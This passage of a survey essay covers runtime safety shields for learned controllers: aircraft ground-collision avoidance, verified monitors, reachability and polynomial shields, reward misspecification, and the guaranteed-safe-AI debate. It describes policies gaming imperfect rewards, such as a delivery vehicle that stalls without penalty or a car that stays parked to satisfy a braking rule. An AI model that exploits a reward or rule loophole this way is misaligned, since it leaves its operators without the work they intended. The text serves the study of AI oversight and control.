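The optimiser may also fail to return an answer because of the rounding errors that affect projection, or because a nonlinear search runs out of time. Zhong and colleagues specify a fixed order of fallbacks for when no proposed action is acceptable. The robot first tries a safe stop, then reverses to an earlier state that had an acceptable action, then searches again with more candidates, and finally asks a human to take over. They require the stop to be checked in advance for every state in the operating range.

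Delay also increases the distance the car needs. If a new command takes effect 0.05 seconds late, the car may accelerate for 0.15 seconds instead of 0.1, and the distance it needs rises from 36.4 to 37.9 metres. The cycle time T in the proof must therefore include the longest possible computing and actuator delay. Clement and colleagues handled a known steering delay by predicting the state at the end of the delay and applying the filter to that state. A table lookup takes a predictable time, while an iterative search needs a cap on its iterations and a fallback for when it reaches the cap. Late backups caused all of Desai and colleagues' drone crashes, which shows that the timing part of the proof matters as much as the envelope.

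The compiled program also has to compute the formula correctly. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) discusses Copilot, a tool that turns descriptions of runtime monitors into C code. The paper separates validating that a monitor enforces the intended property from verifying that the C code does what the description requires. Validation is needed because even C code that implemented the two-second rule correctly would still let the car crash.

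### Shields with machine-checked proofs

Recent projects have produced machine-checked proofs of different parts of a shield. *HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the formula of a monitor that decides whether a robot can still brake before hitting an obstacle. It translates the formula through a series of increasingly detailed languages and proves in the Coq proof assistant that each translation preserves the formula's meaning. The proof accounts for the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic. It ends at LLVM IR, a low-level language, and leaves the compilation from there to machine instructions to other projects.

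In *LeanSafeHRC*, Rashid (2026) writes both the monitor and its proofs in Lean, so the theorems apply to the program that runs. To protect people working beside a robot, the monitor compares distance, speed and contact force with set limits and assigns one of four risk levels. Depending on the level, the robot continues, slows down, makes a protective stop or makes an emergency stop. Rashid proves that the robot continues at normal speed only when the assessed risk is "safe", and that the monitor always chooses the mildest response its policy allows.

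The proof has no model of how the robot moves, so it doesn't show that the limits are large enough. If someone set the stopping distance for the braking example to 10 metres, every theorem would remain true, but the car would hit the obstacle at 20 metres per second. Rashid leaves the choice of limits to each application and has tested the monitor on seven example states, but not on a robot or live sensor data.

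Feng and colleagues' method covers the motion that Rashid's leaves out. It also lets the envelope grow as measurements tighten the shield's bounds on the plant's behaviour. Once an engineer has proved the model, the ModelPlex tool can extract the runtime check from it.

Large existing programs are harder to connect to a proof. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) studies the steering and speed controller of Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. The controller was too complicated to prove in KeYmaera X, so Ishii proved a simpler model that may choose any path curvature and acceleration within certain limits. He then checked recordings of simulated drives to see whether the real program had stayed within those limits. The vehicle came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target points and within about 0.8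 metres per second of its target speeds. The proof covers every run of the simple model, but the evidence that Autoware's code stays within the model's limits comes only from the recorded drives.

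## What have shields achieved in use, and what do they cost?

The best-known shield in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulled the unconscious F-16 student out of a dive in 2016. US Air Force F-16s have carried it since 2014. It overrides a human pilot, so its record is only indirect evidence about shielding neural networks. Direct evidence comes from a few test programmes and a larger number of simulations, which also measure how much shields reduce performance and add computing time.

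### How Auto GCAS decides to act

Auto GCAS finds the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial navigation and looks up the ground ahead in a stored terrain map. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it reduces the terrain to a two-dimensional profile of the highest points while constantly recalculating the path a recovery would take. It starts the recovery if that path would hit the profile. On the F-16, the recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the acceleration of gravity, and it ends as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. Auto GCAS is therefore a shield that simulates its backup controller instead of looking up a stored envelope.

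Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so an automatic recovery that starts too early gets in their way. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the designers defined "too early" using a measure called time available, which is zero for a recovery that would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds available is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In the 2016 dive, the F-16 lost more than 900 feet per second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 1,350 feet of descent.

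The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. To avoid doing harm, the system does nothing during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or after a failure in a subsystem it depends on. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering, it stays inactive during landings. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, choose smaller safety buffers for low flying, or turn the system off.

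This order gives up some protection so that pilots will not switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided nuisance recoveries, whether its manoeuvres resembled their own, and whether training had demonstrated its reliability.

### The service record

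Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground has caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company, which helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Both totals appear to be several years old, so the current figure may be higher.

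Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that developers flew 103 test flights before Auto GCAS entered service, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If those recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies, the standard calculation for failure-free tests supports a failure rate below about one in 560 recoveries at 95% confidence. Shapiro also reports that the Air Force forecast around 2016 that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. Lockheed Martin's count of pilots saved already exceeds the forecast of 10.

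The system's failure rate is harder to determine. The programme stalled in the 1990s and revived after a 2003 review by Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician. Mapes found the earlier accident study unusable because it counted deaths without giving flying hours to compare them with. Lockheed Martin and the laboratory likewise report saves without the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway or the number of unnecessary recoveries. The laboratory's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these fatal crashes describes the system's capability, not a rate observed in service.

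When Auto-GCAS had four saves, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test squadron was still testing fixes for issues found in the field. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that pilots generally trusted the system and attributed its faults to hardware.

Many F-16s still fly without the automatic ground collision avoidance system. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up its installation. According to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), the United States released new flight-control software in July, and the two countries were still testing it in October.

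Auto GCAS shows that a monitor with one fixed recovery can work for years on a real aircraft. But pilots seldom need it, since Lockheed Martin's dozen saves come from more than 600 equipped aircraft over several years. A learned policy might head for the ground far more often, and each time the map, the sensors or the buffers could be wrong. Auto GCAS also relies on a trained pilot when it stays inactive, as during landing, and a learned controller would need some other safeguard at those times.

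### Flights of learned controllers

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that experimental software can fly. In 2023, machine-learned controllers flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the software at any time, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which ran the programme, said they never needed to during the dogfights. This arrangement reversed the roles in Auto GCAS, since a learned controller flew and humans were the backup. The result is encouraging for the controllers but weak evidence for automatic shields, because people decided when to step in. It also does not show how often any automatic limits acted. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force has begun testing more F-16s that AI agents can fly.

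NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) grew directly out of Auto GCAS. Its developers first reworked the ground-collision software to fit any type of aircraft. From 2015 they added other protections for small drones, such as keeping them within permitted airspace and making forced landings. Hook and Skoog explain in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that each hazard has its own monitor because several simple monitors are easier to verify than one that covers everything.

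Separate monitors can request conflicting manoeuvres. Suppose a drone is about to leave its permitted airspace, but turning back would take it into a hillside. In EVAA, each monitor requests a manoeuvre and reports the consequence of ignoring it. A selector called the Moral Compass then picks the request with the most serious consequence, which here would be avoiding the hill. A second switch handles degraded sensors or other inputs so that the monitors can still help in an emergency. The test aircraft is a drone with a wingspan of almost 15 feet and a maximum take-off weight of 115 pounds. Hook and Skoog describe the design but give no flight results or intervention counts.

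Other trials are smaller. Miller and colleagues cite a 2022 flight test of a collision-avoidance neural network under run-time assurance. Hobbs and colleagues point to the Robotarium, a laboratory of small robots that researchers program remotely, where a filter keeps their programs from causing harm. Several of the newest results come only from simulation, including Clement and colleagues' racing car and Rastgoftar's hypersonic aircraft, both from 2026.

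### What caution costs

A cautious shield takes control when it doesn't need to. One way to measure this is the share of time the untrusted controller stays in control. Miller and colleagues compared a monitor based on reachability analysis with their learned switch in simulated tasks where vehicles follow a leader. The untrusted controllers were hand-written, so the results measure how restrictive the monitors are but don't show how neural policies behave.

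| Task | Untrusted controller in charge: reachability monitor | Untrusted controller in charge: learned switch | Time per decision: reachability monitor | Time per decision: learned switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 12–19% | 54–72% | 5–11 ms | 4 ms |
| Following a turning vehicle | 20–36% | 48–53% | 38–40 ms | 3–4 ms |
| The same, with an obstacle | 76–78% | 49–54% | 92–97 ms | 3–4 ms |
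| Aircraft among obstacles | 65–66% | 86–89% | 178–193 ms | 3–4 ms |
| Four aircraft following one | 54% | 47% | 876 ms | 6 ms |

The reachability monitor slows down as the task gets more complex. In a control loop running ten times a second, it would barely keep up with one vehicle and an obstacle, and with four followers each decision would take almost nine cycles.

Only the car-following monitor used a proper envelope. In the other tasks, the monitor intervened only when it predicted a forbidden state, which can be too late, so those percentages don't measure what is lost by guaranteeing safety. Even the car-following results include a violation in one of the three variations, which should be impossible if the envelope is correct and the car starts inside it.

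The share of time the untrusted controller is in charge is also an imperfect measure of performance. In 100 random trials with the turning vehicle, that share was only 7% under the reachability monitor, against 57% under the learned switch. Yet the vehicle stayed closer to its leader under the reachability monitor, at an average distance of 99 instead of 177, so the backup controller evidently did much of the job well. A direct measure, such as how long the task takes, avoids this problem. The shield on Desai and colleagues' drone increased flight time by 40%.

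### Policies that rely on their shield

Krasowski and colleagues found that a shield prevents accidents during training. However, the policy may never learn to avoid danger by itself, and Miller and colleagues note that the shield then has to stay in place during deployment.

This dependence can be strong. When Phan and colleagues trained pendulum networks without a penalty for unsafe proposals, the networks lasted about 15 steps on average before proposing an unsafe action. If the shield stopped working in a loop that runs ten times a second, such a network would propose an unsafe action about a second and a half later, on average. Networks trained with the penalty did not have this problem, so protection during training does not have to create dependence.

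Human pilots may also adapt to a shield. The 2017 field study of Auto GCAS found that a display cue that lets pilots anticipate the system's action could change how they fly. An off switch makes sense in an F-16 because the pilot can still fly without the system. But if a policy was trained to rely on its shield, switching the shield off could cause the accident the shield was meant to prevent.

### A small program as the shield

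Replacing reachability analysis with a formula can reduce a shield's computation. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to generate both the formula and a simple backup controller automatically, using the trained network as a guide.

Their main example is a pendulum that must stay upright. Its state is its angle η and its rate of rotation ω, and the backup program has the form

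command = θ₁η + θ₂ω

The search starts with both numbers at zero and tries small random changes. It favours changes that bring the program's commands closer to the network's, and it heavily penalises any run that reaches a forbidden state. The result in this case was −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes the pendulum back harder the further it leans and the faster it falls.

A solver then searches for a polynomial barrier function E that proves the program safe. The states where E ≤ 0 form the safe operating envelope. If one program cannot cover all the starting states, the method finds a state the program missed, builds another program for the region around that state, and joins the two with an if-statement. With the angle limit tightened to 23 degrees, the pendulum needed three such programs.

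In operation, the shield only has to evaluate the polynomials at the predicted next state. Zhu and colleagues simulated 15 systems for 1,000 runs each, with 5,000 steps in a run. Seven of the networks never failed and never triggered the shield. Six of the other eight show the range of results:

| System | Failures without the shield | Interventions with it | Extra running time | Steps to settle: shielded network | Steps to settle: program alone |
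|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6% | 7 | 10 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 10% | 44 | 59 |
| Pole on a cart | 47 | 1,799 | 6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 5% | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21% | 694 | 1,135 |

The shield prevented every failure across all 15 systems and added between 2% and 21% to the running time. The verified program is safe by itself, but the last two columns show that it takes about three times as long as the shielded network to settle on the cart and the self-driving car, which is a reason to keep the network. The comparison does not include the unshielded network, so it does not show how much the shield reduces performance.

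A shield can intervene often without being too cautious. In the eight-car platoon, every intervention happened when the state was actually unsafe. After each correction the network proposed another unsafe action, and the shield needed several corrections to bring the cars back to a region the network could handle. The oscillator's shield was less precise, and about a quarter of its interventions were unnecessary.

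Designers can enlarge the envelope by using a higher-degree polynomial, which takes longer to evaluate. In a separate test on the pendulum, raising the maximum degree from 4 to 8 cut interventions by 24% and increased the extra running time only from 7.8% to 8.8%. For the self-driving car, the same change cut interventions by 4% and raised the extra time from 7% to 27%. For the eight-car platoon, the solver found no valid polynomial of degree 8 within two hours.

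The network also helps find the simple program. When Zhu and colleagues limited the pendulum's command to between −1 and 1, training a linear controller directly by reinforcement learning failed, but imitating a trained network quickly produced one that they could prove safe. Replacing a shield is faster than retraining the network. After they made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, generating a new shield took under ten minutes, while training networks of the size used in that test took at least 25 minutes.

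The proofs apply to simplified equations. The method requires polynomials, so Zhu and colleagues replaced the non-polynomial functions in the pendulum's equations with polynomial approximations. They also treated motion as a series of 0.01-second steps. A proof for a real pendulum would have to allow for the errors from both simplifications.

### Running the shield only where it is needed

Another way to save time is to prove that the policy is safe in part of its input space and turn the shield off there. Corsi, Amir and colleagues tested this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) on Particle World, a simulated task in which a policy steers to a target past obstacles. They trained more than 250 policies and chose the best five. None of these collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs on which each would act unsafely. In a further test without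 a shield, the five policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%.

A conventional shield eliminated the collisions, but the policies took 31 to 40 times as long to run. It checked every action against 1,000 logical formulas and changed only 5% to 11% of them. The remaining checks confirmed actions that were already safe, and Corsi and colleagues avoid many of these in four steps:

1. A sampling program divides the possible inputs into regions and estimates which ones are safe.
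2. A network verifier tries to prove each region that looks safe. If it finds a counterexample, the region counts as unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000, into fewer and larger ones. This can include some safe inputs, which wastes time but does no harm.
4. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in one of the merged regions.

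The shield then ran on 29% to 45% of steps in Particle World, and running times fell by 41% to 65%, to between 13 and 22 times those of the bare policy. This overhead is still far larger than that of Zhu and colleagues' polynomials. Neither study's relative figures show whether a shield meets a real deadline, because a small network may run so quickly that even 40 times its running time is acceptable.

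The figures were better in a robot-navigation task, where the full shield multiplied running time by 4.4 to 4.8 and the selective one by 1.5 to 3.6. But Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal proof in this task to save time and relied on the sampling program's estimates, so these savings come with only a probabilistic guarantee.

Checking whether the shield is needed also takes time. For one navigation policy, the selective shield ran on only 1.3% of steps. If running time depended only on how often the shield ran, it would have been about 1.05 times that of the bare policy, but it was measured at 1.6 times. Most of the difference probably comes from looking up the current region at every step. Selective shielding therefore makes most sense when the shield is slow. With a polynomial shield that adds 5% to running time, the lookup could take more time than it saves.

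The proved regions are also valid for only one set of weights, so retraining the network means proving them again. In Particle World, the proofs took about two hours per policy on a computing cluster.

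## What can a safety rule leave out?

Shields prevented every failure in Zhu and colleagues' 15 simulated systems, where a failure meant entering a state that the designers had forbidden. If the designers had overlooked a hazard, the shields would not have kept the policy away from it. Listing forbidden states is still much easier than writing a reward that captures everything a controller should do, which is one of the main arguments for shields.

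### Why rewards miss their purpose

A reward is a formula that stands in for what the designers want. Training searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour the designers never thought of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) relates this to Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks a goal well in normal conditions can stop tracking it once someone optimises for the measure.

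The delivery vehicle of Imrie and colleagues is a documented example of such a gap. It starts each mission with 250 units of energy, uses one per time step whatever it does, and must reach the goal before they run out. The reward pays for each step's reduction in the distance D to the goal. Over a run of T steps, these payments add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Apart from the discount on later rewards, the total reward depends only on where the vehicle starts and finishes. Arriving after 400 steps therefore earns the same reward as arriving after 100, although the energy would have run out at step 250. Training runs could last 500 steps. Standing still also has no penalty, so the vehicle loses nothing by stopping in front of the obstacle but risks losing 10 points if it tries to get round it.

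In about 32% of the 1,000 test missions, the vehicle neither arrived nor hit the obstacle, so it ran out of energy. The successful missions took only 89 steps on average, so most of the vehicles that ran out were probably not just a little slow. They may have stopped or circled, which the reward barely discourages, although too little training could have had the same effect. Imrie and colleagues also warn that a vehicle could learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which would earn the full reward but could be dangerous depending on how the vehicle carries its cargo.

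The penalties introduce trade-offs that nobody derived from the safety requirements. One collision carries the same penalty as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. The requirements allow 20 steps in these zones per mission, but every step carries the same 0.1-point penalty, whether or not it exceeds that limit.

### Limits on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process counts violations as a separate cost and sets a limit on the expected cost per run. Because the limit applies only to the average, it permits rare disasters. Suppose that a disaster costs 1,000 and the limit is 0.1. A policy that causes one disaster in 10,000 runs and otherwise behaves perfectly has an expected cost of

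1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1

A policy that averages one disaster per 10,000 trips meets the limit on average cost. A policy that scrapes a bumper on every trip, at a cost of 0.1 each time, meets it equally well. A fleet making 10,000 trips a day would average one disaster a day under the first policy and none under the second.

Tests can easily miss the difference. A trial of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the measured average penalty is zero. If a disaster does occur, the average is at least 1, ten times the limit. Raising the penalty for a disaster makes the limit stricter, but holding disasters to one in a billion runs under the same limit would require a penalty of 100 million for an event that training would almost never encounter.

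A designer can describe the concern better by limiting the probability of a disaster directly, or by limiting the average cost of the worst 1% of runs. That average is 10 for the policy with rare disasters and still 0.1 for the one that scrapes bumpers. But the designer still has to estimate how often a very rare event happens.

The evidence for the delivery vehicle has a similar weakness. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the test result is an average of 15.9 across missions. If half the missions avoided the zones and the other half spent 32 steps in them, the average would be 16, but half the missions would break the rule.

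### What a shield can enforce

A rule that forbids certain states applies to every run and doesn't require deciding how much of one goal to trade for another. If its assumptions hold, the shield enforces the rule even when the reward is badly written. But many things people want from a controller are not rules of this kind.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that formal methods, the branch of computer science that deals with proofs about systems, uses "safety" in a strict sense that goes back to Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider in the 1980s. If a system violates a safety property, some finite history of its behavior is enough to show it. Once a car has hit a wall, for example, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as the car reaching its destination. No finite history can show a violation of this kind of property, because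 a car that has not arrived yet might still arrive.

A shield blocks an action only if it would cause a violation or make one unavoidable. Waiting one more step does not prevent the car from arriving later, so a shield enforcing the rule that the car must eventually arrive never blocks waiting. A policy that waits at every step therefore passes every check, even though the car never arrives.

The braking rule from the envelope calculations, d ≥ v²/12, doesn't require the car to move. If the car is parked 50 metres from the obstacle, v is zero and the rule requires only that 50 ≥ 0. A policy that always outputs zero acceleration would keep the car parked and satisfy the rule forever. With no violations and no interventions, the car would appear to have a perfect record in most tests of shields. Only the reward favours moving, so whether the car does its job still depends on an imperfect formula.

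A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. A failure to "arrive within 250 steps" can be detected at step 250, so a shield can enforce the deadline by tracking the time left and allowing an action only if the backup controller could still arrive in time. This requires a backup that can complete the task, so a controller that only brakes is not enough. If engineers already have an assured controller that can complete the task, the only remaining reason to use a learned one is that it performs better.

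In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) test a shield that does part of the task. Their policy sets the throttle of a simulated F-16. They write the rule in signal temporal logic, a language for stating that a measured quantity must meet a condition "always" or "eventually" within a time interval. In the basic version, airspeed must stay within 5% of its target throughout the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run, so the aircraft has to reach that range by second 50. At each step the shield predicts the airspeed for different throttle settings, adds a margin for prediction error, and looks for a setting that satisfies the rule.

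The hardest test narrowed the band to 2% over the last 5 seconds. It also added sensor noise, delays, different aerodynamics, a throttle limit and a target speed that jumped partway through. The policy alone met the rule in 12 of 20 runs, and the shielded policy in 19. Twenty runs are too few for a precise failure rate, but they show that a shield can help a policy meet a deadline and that the shielded policy may still fail.

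### What rules omit

A safety rule can leave out hazards that nobody listed. The rule in the F-16 test does not restrict the first 50 seconds of the run, so the aircraft could fly dangerously slowly for most of that time without breaking it. The braking rule covers only what is in front of the car. A policy rewarded for speed might approach an obstacle at 30 metres per second and start braking 75 metres away, at the edge of the envelope. If another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed, with equally good brakes, and its driver reacts one second late, that driver needs a gap of 30 metres and will hit the learned car from behind, even though the learned car never left its envelope. Engineers can add the following car to the rule, but only once they have thought of it.

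Effects on other systems are even harder to list. In a discussion of Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter points out that a proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is harder to prove that the program's ordinary network traffic will not trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, because the rule would have to describe every way the rest of the world could go wrong.

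A safety rule can leave out harm that the system doesn't measure. The delivery vehicle's unsafe zones represent hazards to its cargo, such as radiation or magnetism. The vehicle has no sensor for the damage, so the rule instead limits it to 20 time steps in those zones. The rule therefore allows 19 steps beside a strong source but forbids 21 at the edge of a weak one. A shield could enforce this limit perfectly, but a policy rewarded for progress would use its 20 steps wherever they shortened the route most, even if the exposure there was worst.

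A safety rule can leave out a harm because the model has no variable for it. The simulated F-16 has two state variables, airspeed and engine power, and everything else stays fixed at its value for straight and level flight, so nobody could write a rule in that model about hitting the ground.

**Safety rules can conflict.** Suppose a bus must not hit anyone and must not brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, because standing passengers could fall. At 20 metres per second, it needs at least 66.7 metres to stop within that limit. If a pedestrian steps out 50 metres ahead, the bus has to brake at 4 metres per second squared to stop in time, so it must break one of the rules.

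Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that uses a "rulebook", which ranks rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked. If the bus used one, avoiding the pedestrian would rank above protecting passengers from hard braking, so the bus would brake at 4. NASA's EVAA software resolves conflicts between its monitors in much the same way.

An absolute ranking causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. If avoiding pedestrians always comes before arriving, a trip with even a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting someone is worse than staying parked. The designers have to decide how much risk is acceptable for the sake of arriving, which is the same kind of trade-off that made the reward hard to write.

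### Emergencies in which every option breaks a rule

An aircraft that loses its engine near the ground may have no way to land within its normal limits. A shield that forbids leaving those limits would then have no acceptable action, even if a brief excursion could save the aircraft. Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications*, replace the single limit with three regions. For their simulated aircraft, these are:

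- Nominal: an airspeed of 66 to 79 metres per second.
- Degraded: 61 to 66 or 79 to 84 metres per second, which the aircraft may use for a limited time.
- Critical: below 61 or above 84 metres per second, which the rule always forbids.

Time in the degraded region uses up a budget Q. If ℓ is the cost per second, the landing must satisfy

∫ ℓ dt ≤ Q, with ℓ = 1 − exp(−Kx/5)

Here x is how far the airspeed lies outside the nominal range, in metres per second, and K sets how quickly the cost rises. With K = 1 and a budget of 5, the aircraft could fly for about 28 seconds at 1 metre per second outside the range, or 8 seconds at the edge of the critical region. As K grows, the cost approaches 1 per second throughout the degraded region, so the time allowed there falls towards 5 seconds.

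To compute the envelope, Mballo and colleagues add the remaining budget as a state variable and require that it never falls below zero. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can then solve the problem in the usual way, though with a larger table. The pilot or autopilot can control only the angle of attack and must touch down at no more than 0.91 metres per second.

One study compared three settings of the cost function with a budget of 5. At a height of 30 metres, every state with a guaranteed landing was in the degraded region. A rule that allowed only nominal speeds would therefore have left no guaranteed landing from that height.

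Making the cost function stricter never enlarges the envelope, which makes it easy to search for a suitable setting. Mballo and colleagues required the envelope to include at most 35% of the degraded region and looked for the least strict setting that complied. With that setting, the greatest height from which a landing was guaranteed was 33.5 metres.

The 35% limit, the budget and the shape of the cost function are all design choices. Mballo and colleagues suggest basing the cost on the aircraft's condition, such as how much fatigue its parts can still take, but leave a systematic method for future work. The graded rule also does not help choose the least harmful crash if the engine fails in a state outside the new envelope.

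### Deriving the requirements

Engineers usually look for hazards before they write any rules. In AMLAS-RL, Imrie and colleagues adapt an existing assurance process for machine-learning components to reinforcement learning. The process starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and a description of where the system will operate. Engineers assign some of these requirements to the learned component, then translate them into terms they can train and test for. For an object detector, a requirement might become a maximum rate of missed objects. The delivery vehicle's network controls all of the vehicle's motion, so its requirements needed no translation.

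The team also identifies requirements that conflict with the task, since these are hard to build into a reward. It then writes a training plan and an internal test plan, while a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers cannot see. If a later test fails or shows that the policy is exploiting the reward, the process returns to an earlier stage.

| Requirement for the vehicle | Source | Term in the reward | Test result |
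|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive with energy left in at least 60% of missions | Knowledge of the task | Progress towards the goal; no term for energy | 60.2% |
| Spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones | Hazard study | −0.1 per step | 15.9 on average |
| Hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | Danger to staff who recover damaged vehicles | −10 per collision | 7.56% |

The 20-step limit came from a hazard and operability study, in which a team considers how a system could deviate from its intended operation and what might follow. The study found a substantial risk to the cargo from "around 20 timesteps or more". The requirement sets the limit at 20, which leaves no margin.

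AMLAS-RL assumes that the system-level requirements are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. It gives no formula for deciding whether a 10% collision rate is tolerable or whether the list of hazards is complete. The choice of tests also depends on judgement. The vehicle's failures near the obstacle were found only because someone thought to start it there.

Writing a requirement as a formula can introduce further errors, which a verifier would not detect because it checks only the formula it is given. Imrie and colleagues use a model checker, a program that computes whether a model satisfies a formula. Their printed formulas swap two outcomes, so taken literally they require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions and reach the goal in at most 10%. The printed reward also subtracts a negative penalty, which would add 10 points for a collision.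 The reported results fit the intended versions, so both errors are probably misprints.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the combination of a model, a rule and a proof to advanced AI in general. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
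- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

In the small example of a shielded car, the equations of motion are the world model and the forbidden states are the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are level 3. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in powerful AI, partly because an adversary may find inputs that the testers missed. They add that regulators and the public can examine and challenge an explicit specification.

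The world model could itself be learned. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build models suitable for formal analysis as they gain experience. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone do not show that a learned world model is safe to use.

Critics doubt that anyone can specify harm in an open setting, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. For example, a rule might forbid a chatbot from ever giving harmful advice, but whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. An easily measured substitute for harm could become unreliable once the AI is optimized to satisfy it (Goodhart's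 law).

Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part scheme only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world well enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and examining why it would or would not happen.

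Ammann, who co-authored the proposal, answers such objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann argues that engineers need to formalise only the states that are off limits in a particular application, not all human preferences. They can specify the task separately, as a goal to reach while avoiding those states. As with a shield, they can also require only that a backup controller could recover from whatever the AI does. AI tools could help by searching draft specifications for contradictions and surprising consequences. Ammann adds that most other approaches to AI safety also have a gap between what people intend and what they specify, and that people can at least inspect an explicit specification.

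Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend specifying the whole system instead of each part. Engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian even if they cannot define a correct pedestrian detector.

These replies work well for power grids, supply chains and vehicles, where engineers understand the system well enough to say which states are dangerous, but they don't answer the objection for open settings. Ammann agrees that formally specifying safety for chatbots looks intractable. One commenter on the post, who attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted, complains that advocates discuss closed domains when defending the proposal's feasibility but AI in general when arguing for its importance. Another asks how anyone could specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology, since Ammann presents the approach as a way to use systems that might be able to do so.

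Another reply is to list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. One proposal would make DNA synthesis machines produce only sequences with a proof of safety, which Hatfield-Dodds considers far beyond current biology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of that proposal, responds in the discussion of Ammann's post that a biosafety board could approve a list of sequences and the machine would refuse all others, without needing to determine whether a sequence is harmful. An operational design domain, the declared conditions under which a system is approved to operate, similarly excludes roads and weather that nobody has assessed for a vehicle. Such lists protect against some unknown hazards, but they also block harmless options that haven't been approved yet.

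Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on the proposal through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that ARIA cancelled plans for a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were gaining the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also broadened its tools from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas. The programme's updated thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), said that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely.

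Ammann expects AI systems to produce proofs on a much larger scale, and people would then most need to check the specifications and assumptions. The programme is therefore developing tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. It is also interested in ways for affected people to deliberate about which risks are acceptable.

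## Does the guarantee hold when the world differs from the model?

A shield's proof holds whatever action the policy proposes, even in situations that did not occur in training. But the proof depends on a model of the plant and on a disturbance set, the range of model errors and outside influences that it allows for. If the plant's behaviour falls outside that range, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the plant.

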